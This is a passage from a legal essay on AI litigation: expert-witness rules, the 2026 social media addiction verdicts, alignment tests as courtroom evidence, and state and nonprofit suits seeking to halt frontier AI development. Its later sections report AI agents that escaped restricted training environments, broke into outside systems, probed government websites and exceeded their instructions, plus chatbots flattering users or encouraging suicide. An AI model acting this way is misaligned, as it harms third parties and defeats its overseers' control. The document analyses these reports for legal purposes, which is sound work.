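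Privacy law is a weaker objection to reporting a credible emergency. OpenAI relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosure of users' messages, to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed, but Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it permits but does not require a provider to tell the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone faces an immediate danger of death or serious injury.

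## Expert witnesses and the social media trials

If a chatbot case reaches trial, jurors will learn about safety research mainly from expert witnesses. Other witnesses generally describe what they saw, heard or did, but an expert may also give opinions and explain other people's studies. Each side hires its own experts, and the judge decides whether their methods are sound enough for the jury to hear their testimony.

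None of the suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies discussed so far has reached a jury. The closest completed example is the litigation over social media addiction, in which young people argued that platforms such as Instagram and YouTube had damaged their mental health.

### The federal and Californian tests

Federal judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, two children with birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. Their experts reanalysed earlier studies, but the lower courts excluded this work because it was not generally accepted by other scientists. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one consideration. A judge should also consider whether the theory can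 be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method is wrong, and whether there are standards for using it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court extended this screening to engineers and others whose expertise comes from practice.

Since a 2023 amendment, Rule 702 has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Judges exclude experts on this basis. In litigation over heavy metals in baby food, a federal judge in San Francisco excluded some opinions about whether the metals cause autism and attention deficit disorder, according to Law360's *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food* (2026).

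The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California state court, where the main test for expert testimony comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company claimed lost profits, which its expert put as high as $1 billion by assuming the company would have become a market leader. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony. Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes opinions that are speculative, rest on material experts could not reasonably use, or do not follow from that material. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) describes this test as similar to *Daubert*. But the judge may not choose between competing experts and should exclude only clearly unreliable opinions.

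California also has an older rule, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), that a new scientific technique must be generally accepted by scientists before courts admit evidence based on it. The rule could matter if an expert offers a reading of a model's internal activity as proof that the model was deceiving a user, because jurors might treat the technique as a lie detector.

### General and specific causation

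Lawyers split the scientific part of causation in two. General causation means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation means that it harmed this claimant. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court, who oversees California's coordinated social media cases, explained that a general causation expert need not discuss the individual claimant. That is the role of an expert who knows the claimant's history and the other possible causes.

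Statistics about a population can sometimes help with specific causation. Suppose heavy users of a product develop an illness at R times the rate of otherwise similar people. If the product is responsible for the difference, the share of heavy users' cases that it accounts for is

(R − 1) / R.

If the relative risk, R, is 1.5, the product accounts for a third of the cases, and if R is 3, it accounts for two thirds. The share passes one half, the usual standard of proof, only when R is above 2. When *Daubert* went back to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the claimants lost largely because their experts' statistics did not show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Evidence about an individual claimant can raise or lower the probability that the product caused their harm. For chatbots, R would be hard to estimate even roughly, because people already in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot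 heavily.

Two California appeals show how much research a general causation expert needs. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a railway worker had died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. The trial judge excluded three experts for his son, partly because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. One expert had calculated that exposure like the worker's would cause roughly 2,900 to 3,900 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. The appeal court held that all three could testify. It reasoned that an expert may draw a conclusion nobody has published, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a trial because the medical literature is incomplete.

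The claimants in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023) lost even though they had one very good study, a randomised trial that found more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients who took a diabetes drug. The researchers had tested for many outcomes and warned that this result might be a false positive. The claimants' expert admitted that it could have been due to chance, yet he relied on that trial alone to conclude that the drug caused heart failure and left out other human studies that had found no link. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

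### The ruling on experts in Los Angeles

Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the claimants' general causation experts. In September 2025 she admitted ten but barred them all from discussing the companies' intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025). *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that the expert she excluded, a Danish clinical psychologist, had done no research and gave no methodology for her opinions. Her experience treating patients did not qualify her to speak about causes across a population.

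Most of the admitted experts based their opinions on large reviews of other people's research. Gary Goldfield gathered five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal. They include the correlation's strength and consistency, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether harm increases with exposure. Goldfield also cited a 2023 brain-imaging study by Maza and colleagues, in which adolescents who often checked social media later responded more strongly when they expected social feedback.

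The companies' main objection was that these studies did not separate the effects of a platform's design from those of the posts people saw on it. The distinction matters because Section 230 covers only claims over the posts. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot conceded that she could not name an experiment in which two groups saw the same posts through different features. Kuhl did not think this was a reason to exclude Bagot. Many of the studies had found harm whatever the users were viewing, and Kuhl thought this tended to suggest that design was responsible. That inference is questionable, because a study that doesn't account for content can't rule it out as a cause. But Kuhl was deciding only whether a jury could hear Bagot's opinion.

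The companies also argued that the experts had drawn causal conclusions from correlations. A study of Icelandic adolescents, for example, linked overuse of several platforms to later symptoms of depression and panic disorder, but cautioned that the link might not be causal or large enough to matter clinically. Kuhl replied that the communications researcher Drew Cingel had cited it only as evidence of an association, alongside many other studies. Bagot explained that researchers cannot run a double-blind trial of social media, because participants know whether they are using it.

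The main diagnostic manual for psychiatry does not list social media addiction, and a 2024 National Academies report found too little evidence of harm to adolescents at the population level. Neither fact affected the admissibility of the expert testimony, and Kuhl left the companies to raise such points in cross-examination.

The experts could also use the companies' internal research. The companies objected that the documents had not been peer-reviewed, but Kuhl saw no reason why an expert on a product's dangers could not consult the maker's own records. She noted that the companies themselves discussed "problematic use" in the documents. However, she left jurors to decide whether the companies "knew or should have known" of the danger to children. She did not let Goldfield testify that they did, because he had no expertise in what companies know.

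Arturo Béjar's testimony is the closest parallel to what an AI safety researcher might offer. Béjar is a security engineer who worked on user safety at Meta. After leaving in 2021, he tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as advertised and concluded that they were ineffective. No academic literature supported his method, but he had done this kind of testing inside technology companies for decades. Kuhl let him testify about the tests and about how features such as infinite scroll encourage excessive use. She did not let him give an expert opinion that Instagram causes depression or eating disorders, because he was not a clinician.

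Meta once estimated that fewer than ten people in the world had Béjar's qualifications, and that most of them were retired or worked for its competitors. Claimants suing a frontier developer may have similar trouble finding experts.

### The verdicts of 2026

The first of these cases to go to trial in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and suffered severe mental harm. *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Bagot spent four days on the witness stand. California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* reports that the psychiatrist Anna Lembke testified that about 40 per cent of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now came with social media addiction. This shows a change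 in one clinic's patients, which is weak evidence about causes. The defence challenged the addiction diagnosis and suggested that other events in K.G.M.'s life, such as a parent's divorce, could explain her problems.

In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable, concluding that they had deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. The psychiatrist Allen Frances reports in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* that the jury awarded $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages. The companies can appeal the verdict, and it does not bind juries in other cases. But it shows that a claimant can win with largely correlational research if the judge lets experts interpret it.

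Days earlier, according to Andhov's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?*, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for failing to protect young users adequately from sexual predators. The two sums measure different things because New Mexico was enforcing state law, whereas K.G.M. sought compensation for her own injury and had to show that the platforms had contributed to it.

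The New Mexico case may be the better model for Florida's suit against OpenAI. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its law on deceptive trade practices. Andhov explains that the state's lawyers cite research to argue that ChatGPT is less reliable than OpenAI's marketing suggests. This research includes a 2025 study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45 per cent of the time. The study could help show that a marketing claim was false, though not what caused a particular death.

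According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, the case between Meta and a group of states was heading for an advisory jury in August 2026. A judge may consider an advisory jury's verdict but need not follow it. In August, Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement with state attorneys general, and in October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, making many similar allegations.

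Judges in the social media cases have restricted defence experts too. *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a federal judge excluded important defence opinions in March. In July, in the states' case, the court tentatively barred Meta's expert Justin McCrary from testifying about causation or relying on other people's research outside his field (MLex, *Meta loses bid to block US states' damages expert*, 2026). The same ruling let the states' expert Carl Saba testify about Meta's profits from teenagers and the number of allegedly harmful encounters on its platforms. An AI researcher who tried to summarise the psychiatric literature for a jury might face the same objection as McCrary.

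The defence has kept its most effective argument on specific causation, which is that something else caused the claimants' distress. Before later trials in Los Angeles, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides have also argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Families suing OpenAI are likely to face equally painful questions about their relatives' lives.

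### Alignment evidence under the same tests

Many AI safety evaluations have no known error rate. Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader makes mistakes. If the grader in OpenAI's sycophancy test caught 90 per cent of flattering replies but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of acceptable ones, the scores of 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o and under 6 per cent for GPT-5 would correspond to true rates of about 11 per cent and at most about 1 per cent. Correcting for these errors would make GPT-5 at least nine times better than GPT-4o, instead of a little over twice as good. Even a small error rate can therefore change the evidence a jury hears about how much safer another design was.

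A federal judge could exclude an evaluation because of its error rate, though that is only one factor in *Daubert*. A judge applying *Sargon* would probably leave many such weaknesses to cross-examination. Béjar's example should help researchers who test models for a living, particularly if the developer uses similar tests itself. But they would still need data from real conversations to show that their tests predict what happens over months of use.

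Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, should cause less difficulty. Under *Garner*, publication is not a condition of admissibility in California, and under *Daubert*, peer review is helpful but not essential. But a preprint that reaches the jury may still fall far short of the general acceptance needed for a failure-to-warn claim in California.

Results on older models raise a question that also arose in the Supreme Court case *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), which is whether an expert's data support the expert's opinion. An electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received enormous doses. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because the gap between the data and their opinion was too great. Alignment researchers call the models they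 deliberately train to misbehave "model organisms", and a defence lawyer could compare them to the mice in *Joiner*. An expert who relied on either older models or model organisms would have to explain why the product in the lawsuit would behave in the same way.

Kuhl was more willing to allow evidence from related products. She let Bagot use research on internet and gaming addiction, and let Goldfield treat the platforms as a group, because the companies had not shown that the platforms were too different. An AI developer might be able to show that its models are too different by documenting how it changed the training and safeguards between versions. It could then argue that a result from 2023 does not apply to a model from 2025. The claimant's best answer would be to repeat the experiment on the version they used. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the claimant may have to ask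 the court to order access.

AI researchers also have an advantage that social media researchers lacked. They can send identical messages to two versions of a chatbot that differ in only one safeguard, which is close to the experiment Bagot could not name.

Both sides can present experts even when the experts disagree, as the treatment of the National Academies report shows. But *Onglyza* is a warning for alignment researchers. A team that tests a model for a hundred kinds of misbehaviour will probably find a few alarming results by chance. If an expert relies on one of those results after other groups have failed to reproduce it, the court may exclude the testimony.

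Claimants will have to prove what a company knew mostly from its own records and statements. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that no industry has documented its foreseeable risks as publicly as AI, and that the most candid companies create the most evidence against themselves. They add that the developers' lawyers will present the same warnings as proof that the companies took safety seriously. A chief executive's remark that AI could be dangerous is weak evidence that the company knew of a specific defect. An internal test showing that a safeguard fails in long conversations would be much stronger evidence, and an expert could explain what the test measured.

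### Thin research and detailed chat logs

After Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, Jane Bambauer, a media law professor at the University of Florida, told Politico that there was "almost nothing" on AI comparable to the research on social media, and that the models keep changing. Dan Drazen, an injury lawyer in Florida, doubted that a court could call the harms foreseeable until they had happened with some frequency. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes research on delusions, dependence and suicide among chatbot users as only beginning to appear. In July, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) reported that chatbot addiction was especially common among boys and men, but that little research explained why.

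The lawyer Carrie Goldberg, who is suing the AI company xAI, replied that causation is easier to show with a chatbot. Her example is a teenager who treats a chatbot as a therapist, is encouraged to die, and dies moments later. A social media claimant might have viewed thousands of posts by strangers, and an expert has to argue about which features kept her watching. The chatbot's replies are all in the log, so the expert does not have to separate the product's design from strangers' posts in the same way.

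Goldberg's argument is strong on specific causation, but it does not fully answer Bambauer. A log can show what a chatbot wrote and what the user did next, but not how many people received similar replies and came to no harm, or how many similar people died without using a chatbot. Drazen's point about frequency seems weaker, because a developer can discover a dangerous pattern through testing before many people have been hurt, and the duty to take care does not require a minimum number of victims.

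A claimant who cannot find an acceptable general causation expert may lose without a trial. In federal litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, the court excluded the claimants' general causation experts, refused to let the claimants testify that the drug had caused their diabetes, and then ruled for the manufacturer. Before deciding on the social media experts, Kuhl asked whether claimants could still describe how the platforms had distressed them (Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*). The companies' lawyer later argued that allowing non-experts to testify about medical causation would be reversible error (Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025)).

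People can describe their own distress without an expert, but a claim about psychosis or suicide will almost certainly need a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist could combine several logs and clinical reports with experiments on sycophancy and research on how delusions develop. *Garner* permits that kind of synthesis in California, but *Joiner* would be a greater concern for the claimant in federal court.

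### AI researchers on the witness stand

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the most prominent AI safety researcher to testify so far. Elon Musk's lawyers called him as a witness on 4 May 2026 in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of breaking their promise to run it as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. It was not a negligence case, so the jury was not asked whether OpenAI had met a standard of care.

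Russell was Musk's only expert on AI itself. According to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, his job was to give background on AI and show that it was dangerous enough to worry about. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he listed risks including discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. He also testified that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a human at most tasks) would have a large and growing lead, and that racing to develop it was in tension with safety.

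Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the federal social media cases, limited such testimony. She told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". When they argued again over how much testimony should concern safety, she pointed out that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space", according to Fortune (2026).

The defence could also point out that Russell had not reviewed OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assessed its internal safety policies. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concludes that cross-examination reduced the legal relevance of his testimony, because he had described an industry's incentives without connecting them to a broken promise. In a negligence case, an expert who explained only that AI is dangerous would similarly leave the jury to guess what the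 defendant should have done. The claimant needs an expert who has read the test results, can name a missing precaution, and can say what it would have cost and how well it would have worked.

Russell charged $5,000 an hour. A forty-hour week at that rate would cost $200,000, which few bereaved families could pay unless a law firm advanced the money. Opposing lawyers may ask experts about their fees in front of the jury. They may also ask about ties to the industry, which could be awkward for safety researchers who have worked for a frontier developer, own its shares or take its grants. Judges can appoint a neutral expert, but they rarely do.

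Experts also face questions about anything they have said before. In Los Angeles the companies searched the claimants' experts' papers, earlier testimony and YouTube videos for contradictions. They confronted Bagot with a 2024 paper she had contributed to, which described many questions about social media and the adolescent brain as unanswered. They accused Lembke of inventing her views on behavioural addiction for the lawsuit, but Kuhl noted that Lembke had written a book on the subject years earlier. An alignment researcher who published a finding and its limitations before any lawyer became interested is in a better position than one who reaches a conclusion after a law firm calls. Careless predictions posted on social media could badly damage a researcher's credibility as a witness.

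Some researchers help one side without testifying. In *Garcia*, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, trained the mother's lawyers in how Character.AI worked, according to its *Policy in Action*. It also says the center researched the product's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots. Such work can determine which design defects a complaint alleges. In federal court the other side usually can't question a consultant who won't testify, so mistakes in the research may go unnoticed until an expert witness has to defend it.

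## Lawsuits that ask judges to halt frontier AI development

Most of the suits described so far ask for money after someone has been hurt. In 2026 state attorneys general and nonprofit groups also began asking judges for injunctions, court orders that would stop companies from developing more capable models. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes larger damages to deal with catastrophes too costly for any company to pay for, whereas these claimants want to prevent the harm. No ruling on their requests had been reported by early December 2026.

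### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. He alleges mainly that they broke Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices by promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable. He also alleges that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, and he wants the court to hold Altman personally liable and order an end to the alleged practices in Florida.

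Uthmeier's lawyers cite a lot of research, much of it about chatbots in general. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that, 90 per cent of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. That figure covers several chatbots, so it does not show how ChatGPT answered. Bean and colleagues' randomised study of medical advice is better evidence. According to the complaint, lay people who used AI, including ChatGPT, got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who worked it out for themselves. This finding is very useful for challenging misleading health advertising, but it is almost no help to a judge deciding whether the next model will be dangerous.

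The defendants moved the case to federal court. It went to Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked for it to be sent back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Anticipating this, the state's lawyers had cited federal rules on children's privacy in the complaint but expressly disclaimed any federal claim. In September a federal judge sent the case back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

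Two weeks later, on 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case ends. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from letting minors use ChatGPT. The order would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

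The motion relies heavily on incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems or tried to. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about some of these incidents at the time. Uthmeier says the company has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026).

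Florida also argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed the order it wants and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI answered that it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI's position is consistent, since a company may want a slowdown only if its rivals slow down too, and it can call for regulation without consenting to an injunction. But Altman's statements will make it awkward for OpenAI to argue in court that a pause would be unreasonable.

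### Why OpenAI paused training

The Associated Press reported on 26 September, two days before Florida filed its motion, that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reported that a spokesperson said after the filing that OpenAI had paused the training until it had more safeguards. Because the pause was reported before the filing, the motion probably did not cause it.

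OpenAI had a more immediate reason to stop. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself linked the pause to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

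It was also the second pause in three months. The first followed a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, which were that attack and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety.

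OpenAI was already under other pressures before Florida filed. By 11 September, Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Employees had resigned, former researchers had issued warnings, and OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage would have given it a commercial reason to train less, and Florida's June lawsuit and the private suits may have added to the pressure, but no public evidence links any of this to the discussion of a pause.

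The pause lets OpenAI oppose the motion by arguing that there is no emergency. Judges are usually wary of that argument because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again, and OpenAI has said that it will. Florida can also use the pauses as evidence about the burden of a precaution (B in the Hand formula), since OpenAI has now twice accepted the burden of stopping. But an open-ended order would be a much greater burden than a pause OpenAI can end when it likes.

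### The eight state suits

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Like Florida, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They want financial penalties and, according to Claims Journal, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

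Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could fill the gap that product liability leaves for models used only inside a company, since an agent can break into someone else's computer before anyone has bought the agent.

With Florida's case, nine state courts will now consider similar claims, and they may disagree. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves in one state, but it can't train a separate frontier model for each state, so one judge's order to halt development would in practice apply everywhere.

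### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits want an order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI cannot complain that it is being singled out, as it did in Florida, because the suit also names its main American rivals.

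Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private claimants can use it to get an injunction or their money back, but not damages. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and claimants may rely on that law even if it gives them no right to sue. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), about a shop accused of selling cigarettes to children. The nonprofits allege that the developers' practices create a public nuisance.

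A judge would try this claim without a jury and, if either side asked, would have to explain the decision in writing. Other developers would learn much more from that explanation than from a jury's general verdict in a wrongful-death case.

The nonprofits' most recent evidence is a series of incidents since July in which, they allege, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, broke into outside systems and acted without human direction. OpenAI allegedly took days to discover the first large incident, and several companies were later reported to be investigating thousands of other events. Florida's motion cites a report of tens of thousands under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. These totals may overstate the number of serious incidents, because an event under investigation may turn out to be trivial.

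The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders at length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has acknowledged AI's potential for "civilization destruction". Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, though a judge might well take his remark as a joke.

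Written documents are harder to dismiss. The nonprofits cite a Google DeepMind paper that describes it as plausible that developers could build AI matching human intelligence by 2030, and that lists harms severe enough to "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite a securities filing, amended two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to list even remote risks in such filings, since investors can sue over what they leave out. But Anthropic could hardly tell a judge that the risk is imaginary after giving investors that warning.

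Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health, safety or the use of a road. Governments have long used the doctrine against polluters and people who block highways. In California the harm must be substantial and affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts there also weigh the social value of the defendant's conduct against the harm. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the source of the problem.

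California courts have applied the doctrine to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017) an appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes and largely upheld an order making them pay for its removal. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous, and the evidence that they knew included early medical research. The ruling helps the nonprofits, who also accuse companies of promoting something they know to be dangerous. But lead paint had been poisoning children for decades, whereas the gravest harms in the AI complaint have not happened.

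Other states' courts have been less receptive. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. Uthmeier faces a similar precedent in Florida, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which an appeals court refused to let Miami-Dade County use nuisance law to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. The court saw the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the judiciary. That ruling binds Florida trial courts unless another of the state's appeals courts disagrees. Uthmeier's deceptive-practices claim is safer because the statute it relies on expressly authorises injunctions.

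### When a judge will order a halt

A claimant who wants an order before trial must usually meet a demanding test. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) describes the federal version, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, that he would suffer irreparable injury before trial, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order. The judge refused the order but offered an early trial on the central claims.

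State courts ask similar questions, but many relax the irreparable-injury requirement when a government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions. This may help Florida, but it will not help the nonprofits.

The US Supreme Court made the federal test for preliminary injunctions stricter in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the noise can injure whales. The Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged. It held that plaintiffs must show that irreparable injury is likely, not merely possible, and that the public interest in a well-trained navy plainly outweighed the harm the groups had described. AI developers would probably make the same public-interest argument about competition with China.

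### Harm that has not happened yet

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September were doubtful about suing over an existential threat before disaster strikes. The closest precedent supports their doubts. In 2008 two men sued to stop the US government from supporting the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

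The nonprofits have two good answers. The first is that physicists had reviewed the collider and published their reasons for thinking it safe, whereas AI developers publish warnings that their technology may be catastrophic. The second is that AI agents have already broken into computers. But the harm from these incidents seems modest so far. According to Condon, the agents on federal websites gathered only public information. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that such break-ins are early signs of something much worse.

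Courts can stop a nuisance before it injures anyone if the danger is great enough. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and ordered the company to dig up the waste. The site had a state permit and had not yet contaminated the water supply, but experts had testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape, and the court found that a nuisance was highly probable.

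One of the judges, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but thought the required probability should fall as the potential harm becomes more severe. This difference could decide an AI case. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disaster would not meet the "highly probable" standard even if a court accepted it, but a much smaller chance of human extinction would be enough under Ryan's approach.

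Amodei's figure also covers the whole future of AI. An injunction against five companies would remove only part of that risk, since developers in China and elsewhere would continue. If the order cut the chance of disaster from 25 to 24 per cent, a strict expected-loss calculation would still justify an enormous cost, but few judges would feel able to say whether the true reduction was one percentage point, ten or zero.

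### Who may sue

State attorneys general can sue to protect the public, but private groups must show standing, meaning a sufficient stake of their own in the dispute. A 2004 ballot measure requires private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

A nonprofit can meet this requirement through its own spending. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had diverted staff time to helping its members deal with an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss, though time spent preparing a lawsuit could not. The AI nonprofits will therefore need records of the time and money they spent responding to the developers' conduct before they started planning to sue. They would have a harder time in federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected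 a similar argument from anti-abortion doctors' groups that had spent money opposing the abortion drug mifepristone.

Another difficulty is that a private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. A catastrophe that threatens everyone equally would give nobody such an injury. The nonprofits may avoid this rule by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but the developers are likely to argue that relabelling a claim should not be enough to escape it.

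### Whether judges can supervise AI development

California courts may decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court refused to decide whether a chain of nursing homes had enough nurses, because a state agency already enforced the staffing rules. The nonprofits can reply that no agency licenses frontier models, so a judge who declined would leave the matter to the companies. California courts are more reluctant to decline when claimants have no other remedy.

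A judge can assess a danger without settling every scientific dispute. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on the Large Hadron Collider, the law professor Eric Johnson argued that courts can examine whether the people vouching for a project's safety have something to gain or keep changing their reasons. In the AI cases, the companies warn of disaster even though they have an obvious financial interest in continuing. That makes their warnings more credible than their reassurances, although talk of AI's world-changing power can also attract investors.

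A court once halted an experiment with a new technology over its unknown risks. Researchers at the University of California planned to spray crops with bacteria genetically modified to prevent frost damage. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the test because the government had approved it without properly assessing the environmental risks. The court did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, and it lifted a broader ban on approving similar experiments. The researchers carried out the test in 1987.

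That case depended on a federal statute requiring environmental reviews, and nothing similar applies to private AI training. It still suggests that judges are more comfortable stopping a particular activity until someone has assessed it than stopping a whole field. Florida's request for independent guardrails is closer to that kind of temporary stop than the nonprofits' request for a general halt is.

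### Free speech and federal policy

Injunctions raise a stronger First Amendment objection than damages do. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers as public nuisances. Courts have since presumed that orders stopping speech in advance are unconstitutional. If building a language model counts as speech, an order to halt development would be very hard to defend.

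The claimants can answer that they want to stop conduct, such as breaking into computers, which nobody has a free-speech right to do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. This reasoning would help defend limits on autonomous agents, but it would be less help to Florida in its attempt to control ChatGPT's first-person language, because that attempt targets the chatbot's words themselves. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open whether such words are protected.

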